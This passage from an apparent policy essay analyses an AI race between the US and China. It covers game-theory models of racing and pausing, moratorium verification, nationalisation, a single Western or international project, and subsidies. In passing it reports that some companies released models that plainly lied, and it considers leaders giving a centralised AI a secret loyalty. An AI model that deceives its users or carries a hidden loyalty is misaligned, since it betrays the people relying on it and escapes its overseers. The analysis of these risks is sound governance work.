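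The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team does not mind if another wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, they take no risk at all.

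Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the model, with two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The modelled teams cannot make agreements, though, so the result does not count against inspections that help states trust one another to stop. It suggests that inspectors should check whether states are keeping an agreement without revealing exactly how capable their AI is.

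### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Advocates of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better description. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only because it fears that the rival will. They illustrate it with payoffs like these:

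| The state's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(In their own table the 0 and the 2 are the other way round. That must be a slip, because it would make holding back the better choice in every case.)

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification would be enough.

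The 11% figure depends on the table rating holding back while the rival races as only slightly worse than a race between both. But the Manhattan Trap assumes that the winner of the race could threaten the loser's survival, which makes both racing and trusting a rival more dangerous. If holding back while the rival races is worth −10 instead of 0 and nothing else changes, the state needs to be 58% sure that its rival will hold back. At −100, it needs to be 93% sure.

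### When would states choose to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, developed a model in which the type of game depends on the circumstances. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. The choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead
- the winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if a safe defeat is as good as a safe win
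- the cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is the harm both states suffer in a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about how, or whether, anyone can build superintelligence, and in the formulas it determines how much the outcome depends on luck.

Roussel and colleagues assume that the winner's AI is safe if the winner paused, and that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. The 15% is their own judgement, informed by expert surveys. In one of these surveys, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

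When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$.

Take a case from their formulas, with *W* at 1 and both Δ and *σ* at 0.1. If both states pause, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning and the laggard 27%. Since a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat nothing, pausing is worth 0.27 to the laggard. If it races alone, its odds rise about 4.5-fold, which takes its chance of winning to 62%. Racing is then worth

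$$0.62 \times (0.85 - 0.15C)$$

That comes to about 0.44 with *C* at 1, so the laggard races, and about 0.25 with *C* at 3, so the laggard pauses. The laggard switches at a *C* of about 2.8. If the frontrunner expects the laggard to race, it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 4.3.

Below 2.8, both states therefore race. Between 2.8 and 4.3, each state does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 4.3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

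A fourth outcome appears when the gap is wider. The frontrunner can then afford to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only real chance. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Their formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| Capability gap | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
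| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A race between evenly matched states remains possible until the harm from a catastrophe is almost nine times the value of winning, though trust could prevent it over most of that range. If one state is well ahead, the laggard would cheat even if it were certain that the frontrunner had paused, so trust would not solve the problem. A long American lead might therefore make it easier for the United States to pause but harder to persuade China to do so.

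Two other changes make a pause more attractive. With the gap at 0.1, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which both states pause from 4.3 to 2.7. Countries could try to reduce the advantage by sharing the benefits of AI, and it would also be smaller if nuclear deterrence survived. Doubling the uncertainty reduces the threshold to 1.4, because a state gains less from cutting corners when luck matters more. Changing the 15% to 5% raises the threshold only to 4.8, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

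### How much the model can show

In the model, one of the two states always wins, even when both "pause", so pausing means developing superintelligence with complete safety. A state that pauses alone keeps a fair chance of winning (38% for the frontrunner in the case above). Under a moratorium, a state would stop work altogether, and if it did so alone it would probably lose to a rival that kept going. If stopping made its loss certain, it would do better to race a racing rival, however bad a catastrophe would be, because the rival would impose the same 15% risk either way. A mutual moratorium could still be stable, but only if each side trusted the other to keep to it.

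Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, each state chooses only once, both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the race ends when one of them wins. In reality, the losing state might carry on and build a second, less safe superintelligence. Governments also answer to voters and parties, so a president facing an election may have reason to reject a policy that would benefit the country in the long run.

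They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear a catastrophe. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a later poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI. But this concern doesn't establish what value of *C* leaders would use in a crisis, since a president may worry about uncontrolled AI and still consider defeat by China worse.

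### What a moratorium would need

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A mutual moratorium avoids this only if each state can check whether the other has stopped.

Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove a state is keeping an agreement often also reveal military secrets. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's forbidden uses from its civilian ones and when the economy does not already depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general meets neither condition but that superintelligence could meet both, since nobody uses it yet and developing it would require exceptionally large data centres. Satellites could find these data centres, while whistleblowers,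 independent auditors and monitoring devices in the chips could reveal what went on inside.

Satellites can already do part of this, as Epoch AI showed when it estimated the number of chips at Horinger. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. An automated AI researcher runs on the same kind of chip as a customer-service chatbot, so a state might hide forbidden research among ordinary commercial work. Separating research computers from those that serve customers would make inspection easier, but companies would bear the cost.

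Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on hardware. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, a project that needed a million chips at the start of a moratorium would need only about 12,000 four years later. The moratorium would have to restrict research into algorithms too, which is harder to monitor, or keep lowering the number of chips a state could use without inspection. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers could build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

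Inspectors would also have to catch cheating quickly, because in a fast takeoff a few months of undetected work could put a state far ahead. An agreement would be much easier to monitor if states made it before an intelligence explosion began, while slower progress gave inspectors more time.

There is less agreement about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of a renewed race would usually keep states from cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect a violation and stop it. They think the threat of sabotage could help enforce a moratorium, and that reliable inspection would make the threat less likely to cause a war by mistake.

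Rendall and colleagues think proposals for international control of AI face many of the obstacles that defeated similar plans for atomic energy, but that cooperation on safety research might still succeed. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods of preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would make the outcome of a race less dangerous whoever won, though it would not stop the race. It also would not require either side to trust the other to stop.

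## Is a fast takeoff a reason to nationalise AI companies?

A fast takeoff would strengthen the case for government control of AI, because a few executives might otherwise control a technology that could decide which country dominates. But a government can control a company without owning it, and a single government-led project would have its own dangers. Whether it would be safer than several private projects depends mainly on how the risks of foreign theft and uncontrolled AI compare with the risk that someone within the country would abuse so much power.

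### From reporting duties to ownership

State control can take several forms:

| Form of control | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Require companies to disclose what their systems can do, how they use them and what has gone wrong |
| Access rights | Test or use a model, or place inspectors inside the company |
| Release approval | Delay or block the release of a model, or sometimes its training |
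| Directed production | Tell a company what to make and whom to supply first |
| Ownership | Hold shares, appoint managers or take over the whole company |

Owning an AI company doesn't always give a government the most control over it. A government that owned half of a company's shares but had no say in its decisions would have less control than a regulator that could stop a training run.

Writers use "nationalisation" for very different arrangements, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can "obscure as much as it clarifies". In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft". Others use "soft nationalisation" for government control over companies that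 stay privately owned. In early 2026, for example, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can oblige companies to accept government contracts. A Fortune article excerpted on SoylentNews suggested that using the Act this way would have been "a sort of soft nationalization".

An ordinary contract may give a government less access to a company's AI than it expects. SoylentNews reports that a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She said no, because for now "We control which models we deploy."

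### Aschenbrenner's government project

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecasts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but doesn't think the government would necessarily have to own the labs. He imagines the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the government. The Defense Department might deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This would be nationalisation in substance, because the government would fully control the most important work even if private shareholders kept their stakes.

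His main reason is secrecy, which he thinks would almost justify the project by itself. A company can't vet and monitor its staff as an intelligence agency does, or defend a data centre against a military attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can't check this, but the labs' weak security makes it somewhat plausible.

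Aschenbrenner's second reason is that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government, because he expects it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first. He argues that courts, laws and a military chain of command have restrained the American state for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably has in mind OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

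A merged project could also pool the country's scientists and chips, and use part of its lead to work on safety without an American competitor catching up. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve this. He expects officials in an intelligence explosion to face urgent decisions every week on ambiguous evidence, which he compares to fighting a war.

Aschenbrenner presents the government project mainly as a forecast, and expects the government to start late, as it did with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Since Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable, he wants it to begin early enough to secure the labs before an intelligence explosion.

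This argument gives the state a different role from the one it has in the five-premise case for a race. Aschenbrenner accepts that progress will be very fast and that a lead will bring power. He wants a government project because he thinks it might make the lead last, keep the AI under control and protect it from attack, and he does not think private labs could. The argument therefore depends on whether one government project would do these things better than several companies under strict rules.

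### Altman's remark and Ackerman's case

On 28 February 2026, Sam Altman answered questions on X about OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon. According to Futurism, he said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He thought nationalisation unlikely on the current path, and Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports that he wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies. His remark shows that nationalisation has some appeal within the industry, but it adds little to the argument because these reports don't include his reasons.

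The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies for reasons that don't depend on a takeoff or on which country would win a race. In an October 2026 column for the news outlet Zeteo, which he reposted with an introduction as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argues that a few very rich men control a dangerous technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. They may be building a machine that could kill everyone or exaggerating its power to raise money, and Ackerman thinks neither is a reason to leave them in charge.

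Ackerman wants the government to seize the companies without compensation and suggests using the Defense Production Act. That would be legally difficult, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The act mainly lets the government place and prioritise orders, which is far less than confiscating a company. Even if a seizure succeeded, it would give the technology to the security state whose ties to AI companies alarm Ackerman, unless Congress and the courts could restrain it.

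The labs' failure could also be a reason to nationalise them. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the two companies may never be profitable but employ remarkable scientists and make useful products. This is almost the reverse of the takeoff argument, in which the danger is that one of them becomes too powerful.

### One Western project or several?

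Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined the case for centralisation in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note that relies more on argument than data. They define centralisation as merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. In practice, they treat "Western" as American. Their definition allows private ownership, but they think centralisation would require substantial government involvement and might amount to nationalisation.

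A merger would remove much of the pressure on American labs to rush. But teams inside the merged lab might still compete, and regulation could also slow separate companies. Davidson and Hadshar add that competition can improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 supports both sides, because a merged lab could have paused without losing ground to competitors, but OpenAI paused anyway.

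The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. If pooling compute lengthened the American lead, the project would have time to slow down when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by centralising its own development, stealing more or even blockading Taiwan to cut off its chip exports. The merged lab might also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

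Pooling compute may extend the American lead only modestly. If both countries pooled all their compute, the lead would grow from about six months to about ten, by the Institute for Progress's rule of thumb. Merging the labs and moving their staff could cancel that gain if it delayed research by four months. The United States would gain more if China did not pool its compute, but either way the project would have to take chips away from paying customers.

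### Would a single project be harder to rob?

Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to have better security, because it would have fewer separate systems to protect and closer help from the intelligence agencies. But it would be a more attractive target. Merging the labs would signal that the United States considered AGI decisive, and China might try harder to steal the technology before the new defences were ready. If the project hired enough people and built enough data centres, it could even have more weak points than the companies it replaced.

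Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is more likely to keep advanced models from other states and criminals than from China, because China is the most capable of stealing them and would have the strongest reason to try harder if development were centralised. This weakens Aschenbrenner's main argument, which is chiefly about Chinese espionage. Davidson and Hadshar also think the government could protect several companies directly or make high security a condition of operating.

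Better security also gives both states more reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning is worth more, and losing is worse, when the loser can't steal the winner's model. Weak security still isn't a good idea, because criminals and other states could also steal the models, but a secure project might need an agreement with China as well.

### Who would restrain the project?

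Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the concentration of power. Competing labs have the expertise to notice when one of them does something dangerous, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which gives other people access to powerful AI. A single project would have less reason to sell its strongest systems and would work more closely with the president and the armed forces. Its leaders could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, because fewer independent experts would be able to detect it.

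To reduce these dangers, a government could publish information about the capabilities of the project's models, let many companies adapt and sell them, and ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because the people in charge could change them and a project with enough power might ignore them.

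Aschenbrenner anticipates this objection and replies that nobody restrains the government's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies arsenals of their own. That is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to unsupervised chief executives. But he also lists generals' ability to refuse illegal orders as a check on government power, and AI that replaced soldiers and officials would weaken that check. Nuclear weapons don't weaken it in this way, because they can't police a country's streets or run its ministries.

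### Is centralisation inevitable?

Davidson and Hadshar don't think a single project is inevitable, though they agree with Aschenbrenner that if it were, it would be better to prepare a good one early. Rising training costs should reduce the number of competitors, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could share the revenue and still cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and the government can work with several contractors at once.

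The leading lab might still outgrow the others through an intelligence explosion. To prevent that, the government could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the lab sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Such rules might keep several American labs competitive, but they would also put valuable model weights in more hands, which Aschenbrenner wants to avoid. The government would have to weigh the risk of Chinese theft against the danger of one lab becoming dominant.

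Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very uncertain. They think the design of projects matters more than their number, since a well-designed single project could be much better than several badly regulated companies.

### What readers replied

Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's study raised several objections on an online forum. One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two projects and 26% with six. The reader argued that a single disaster could be irreversible, because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it.

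One author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. If each of five labs had a 40% chance of solving it, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. That lab could share its method, or use its AI to show that other systems were dangerous. The reader doubted that companies would give away such valuable knowledge.

These calculations treat the labs as independent, but the labs use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. The calculations also don't address whether a safe AI could contain a dangerous one. The author thought that, for the next few years, "one good apple" would probably help more than one bad apple would hurt. He accepted that this could change once AI could design world-ending weapons. A fast takeoff would bring that point closer, so it strengthens the reader's argument for fewer projects.

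The same reader applied this reasoning to theft. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing a model from one central project. If there were three smaller projects instead, and the agency had a 33% chance at each, its chance of stealing at least one model would be about 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance of theft from each were below about 21%. When another reader raised a similar objection, one of the authors replied that security has to be good enough, not the best possible. The author expected the government to be able to give two to five projects the second-highest level of protection on RAND's five-level scale, and perhaps the highest. But if the projects had the same defences, a spy who got through one might get through them all.

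Another reader thought centralisation would greatly slow progress, and argued that fusion research stagnated after governments concentrated their money on one expensive type of reactor. Others doubted this account and thought fusion research had centralised because the problem was hard. Slower progress would be an advantage for someone who wants more time for safety research, but for Aschenbrenner it would defeat much of the purpose of centralising.

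Some readers thought the authors' conclusion depended on their low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, which they put below 10%. Suppose centralisation would cut that risk by a third but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 9% should then oppose centralisation, because it would remove three points of risk and add five, but someone who puts it at 60% should support it, because it would remove 20. The authors replied that even a high estimate would not settle the question, because centralisation might make the race with China worse and so increase the risk from misalignment.

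One author later became more worried about companies racing each other, partly because several had released models that plainly lied and customers had kept using them. He still thought two projects would probably be better than one, but he also thought two would probably be better than six.

### The case for private development

Thierer objects to nationalisation on more general grounds. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and customers decide which ones work. If the government co-owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms, technical approaches and uses to support. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

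Markets discover what works partly by letting companies fail, which is a poor method if one failure could be irreversible. But merging the labs into a single project would leave only one chance to choose the right approach. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that such choices have lasting effects, citing OpenAI's early investment in models that reason step by step, which still helps it in science and mathematics. If the labs had already been merged and the project had chosen differently, no other American lab could have shown that it was wrong.

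Ownership also wouldn't guarantee that the government got what it wanted from a lab. jhallard points out that much of the difference between a frontier lab and a mediocre one comes from a few specialists who can't easily replace one another. Some might leave rather than accept constant monitoring and restrictions on their freedom to quit. Strict vetting could also exclude many Chinese-born researchers, most of whom have so far chosen to stay in the United States.

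David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, agrees that the United States is in a race with China in which "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He compares warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, because both present an imminent catastrophe as a reason for government intervention. He has also warned against nationalisation, Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. According to Futurism, Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, said that companies that threaten white-collar jobs and turn away from the military should expect the government to nationalise their technology.

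Sacks suspects the labs of exaggerating real dangers to get rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Large companies often benefit from regulation that others can't afford. But a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct. There is also now evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' motives, including METR's estimate of faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face.

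His alternative is for the leading labs to slow down on their own. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they needed nobody's permission, because they set the pace of frontier development. He thought product liability already gave them good reason to make their systems safer. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. If losing a few months to regulation would let China win, so would a voluntary slowdown of the same length. He also told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence and dismissed their concern about antitrust law, although that law often forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

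### Control without ownership

Chan and colleagues propose that governments first find out what is happening inside the labs. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving and how they supervise their systems. They would also disclose how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would help to show whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Independent experts might test systems before companies used them internally, or work inside the labs as nuclear inspectors do in power stations.

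Governments could then set conditions for further development. They might limit how fast capabilities could rise, require labs to run certain systems on isolated networks, or arrange with data-centre operators to pause dangerous work. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these powers in advance because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's doubts about regulation. Officials would still have to make hard decisions quickly, but so would the leaders of a government project.

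These powers would carry some of the same dangers as ownership. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Sacks's prediction that officials would use control over releases to censor opinions they disliked. It also cites a Reuters report that senators negotiating a bill want companies to be able to challenge a blocked release in federal court. That right would make abuse harder, but in a fast takeoff, several generations of models could appear before a court ruled.

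Chan and colleagues accept that AI progress might become very fast and that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They don't assume the lead would last or that the state would stay in control. Their proposals would be useful even if progress never became that fast, since governments would at least learn the danger was smaller than they had feared.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" relies on fewer of the race argument's premises. According to *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request makes sense if AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to manage it, even if no country could gain lasting dominance. Under their proposal, governments would develop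 the means to slow down before deciding whether to do so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed more specific rules. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, external testing and evaluators inside frontier labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He accepts that AI could speed up its own development, but doesn't trust each company to judge for itself whether its systems are under control.

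The waiting period would do serious harm if the lead mattered as much as advocates of a race believe. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept working at full speed. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to distil. Sacks objects to any system of approval before release. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares it to queuing at the DMV, the office where Americans get their driving licences, and predicts that the delay would let China win. Whether he is right depends on how the system works. A fixed time limit for decisions would prevent indefinite delays, but it might force officials to approve a model before they understood it.

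### Agreements between countries

Domestic rules can't restrain a foreign rival, so some proposals would involve several governments. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The case for the compact therefore rests on concern that progress could be very fast and that developers could lose control, but not on one state being able to dominate the rest. The compact could in principle apply to both the United States and China, which are G20 members. It is still only a proposal, and serious limits would raise the same verification problems as a moratorium.

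The philosopher William MacAskill goes much further in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggesting a single project controlled by several democracies. His model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would start the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban all other frontier training in their countries, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

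Each founder could use a "kill switch" to shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no country could easily take the AI for itself. Other countries, including China, could join, and those that stayed out but kept to the rules would receive a share of the profits. MacAskill hopes this would give them less reason to steal the technology or attack the project.

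The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but would have no votes. The founders' agreement is the more important protection because, if companies bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, just over two-thirds of the votes. Only the need for other founders' agreement would then stop it from making major decisions alone.

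MacAskill accepts more of the race argument than other proponents of international plans do. He thinks progress could be very fast, that AGI would bring enormous power and that a monopoly could protect a lead long enough for the project to slow down. He doesn't trust any one country to hold that power, and he expects rivals to interfere unless they benefit from the project too. But his international project would still be a monopoly, with most of the dangers of Davidson and Hadshar's single Western project. The founders' vetoes would help only while the people running the AI obeyed them.

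MacAskill tentatively favoured this plan over an American government project or regulated private development, but he has since become less sure. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment because their customers want reliable products. In a slower takeoff, governments would also have more time to correct private companies' mistakes and less reason to give anyone a monopoly.

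## Is a fast takeoff a reason for large public subsidies?

A government has a reason to subsidise AI development if the country would gain far more from winning a race to superintelligence than the winning company would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another $50 billion of spending would raise an American company's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the company expects $2 trillion in profit from winning, the extra chance is worth $20 billion to it, so it won't spend the money. But if winning is worth $20 trillion to the United States, the same extra chance is worth $200 billion, four times what it costs.

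Economists justify public funding for basic research in the same way, because most of the benefits go to people who did not pay for it. A fast takeoff would strengthen the argument for subsidizing AI, because a few months' lead might then decide which country dominates, while the leading company could still charge only for the products it sold.

But companies can also spend too much. If OpenAI spends $50 billion to overtake Anthropic, its shareholders may gain a great deal while the United States as a whole gains little. Companies would also bear only part of the harm if they lost control of their AI, so they have too little reason to be careful. The argument for a subsidy works only if these effects are smaller than the national benefit that companies ignore.

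### The Commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for such spending is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund them at "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". The Defense Department would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

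The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), and the programme was one of its ten key recommendations, out of 32 in total. But Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission offered no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". According to ThePrint, he gave faster permits for data centres as an example of how the government could help, which would require little public money.

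The chapter's evidence for a contest over AI in general is much stronger than its evidence for a race to AGI. In 2024 the United States was ahead in most of what AI development needs. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and estimates of their lag in AI models ranged from at least one year to at least two. The chapter cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Much of that gain would come whichever country reached AGI first, so the estimate does not measure the value of winning.

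The chapter's account of Chinese subsidies is more relevant, and it shows mixed results. State support helped Chinese companies gain a clear advantage in batteries and electric cars. But more than $150 billion of state-led investment since 2014 had not closed the gap in advanced chips, partly because of export controls. Researchers whom the Commission consulted found that most of China's "guidance funds", which combine state and private capital, fell short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and aversion to risk.

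The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the proposal in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), published the day the report came out. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending a race, and no evidence for Helberg's claim about China. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

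Lovely also pointed out mistakes, including a definition of AGI as both "as good as or better than" people and better than the best of them at every task. With a definition this inconsistent, Congress would not know when a programme to acquire AGI had succeeded. A commenter named Seth replied that someone can get technical details wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. He also objected that Lovely relied partly on a Chinese plan from 2017, which is poor evidence of what Beijing privately intended in 2024. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that China is racing to build AGI. Seth himself doubted that it was racing yet, and thought an American push might persuade it to start.

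Later evidence gives Helberg's claim little support. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The Commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new agency for export controls and sanctions. Its recommendation on the AI race that year was in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, so the public can't tell whether the Commission still wanted a Manhattan Project.

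### When a subsidy would pay

The Commission did not publish a calculation of costs and benefits, but the form of one is simple. A subsidy is worthwhile if

$$p \times \Delta w \times V > K + \Delta a \times H$$

where *p* is the chance that the race is decisive, Δ*w* is how much the subsidy raises the country's chance of winning, and *V* is what the country gains by winning instead of losing. On the other side, *K* is the cost of the subsidy, Δ*a* is how much it raises the chance of a catastrophic accident, and *H* is the harm such an accident would do.

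The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the race is decisive, and winning a decisive race is worth $100 trillion. A subsidy of $100 billion raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, so its expected benefit is $400 billion. It also raises the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, and an accident would do $200 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 billion. After subtracting this harm and the cost of the subsidy, the country has an expected net gain of $100 billion.

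The table changes one number at a time:

| Quantity | Starting value | Net result with a lower value | Net result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the race is decisive | 20% | −$200 billion at 5% | +$700 billion at 50% |
| Increase in the chance of winning | 2 points | −$200 billion at 0.5 points | +$700 billion at 5 points |
| Value of winning | $100 trillion | −$220 billion at $20 trillion | +$1.7 trillion at $500 trillion |
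| Cost of the subsidy | $100 billion | +$190 billion at $10 billion | −$300 billion at $500 billion |
| Increase in accident risk | 0.1 points | +$280 billion at 0.01 points | −$700 billion at 0.5 points |
| Harm from an accident | $200 trillion | +$250 billion at $50 trillion | −$700 billion at $1,000 trillion |

People can justify almost any subsidy by assuming a large enough value for winning, or reject it by assuming a large enough harm from an accident. Both values depend on how powerful superintelligence would be, so it would be inconsistent to raise only one. If both are enormous, the cost of the subsidy hardly matters, and the decision depends on how much the subsidy raises the chance of winning compared with the chance of an accident. With the starting values for *p*, *V* and *H*, it must add at least ten times as much to the chance of winning as to the chance of an accident.

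### Money that companies are already spending

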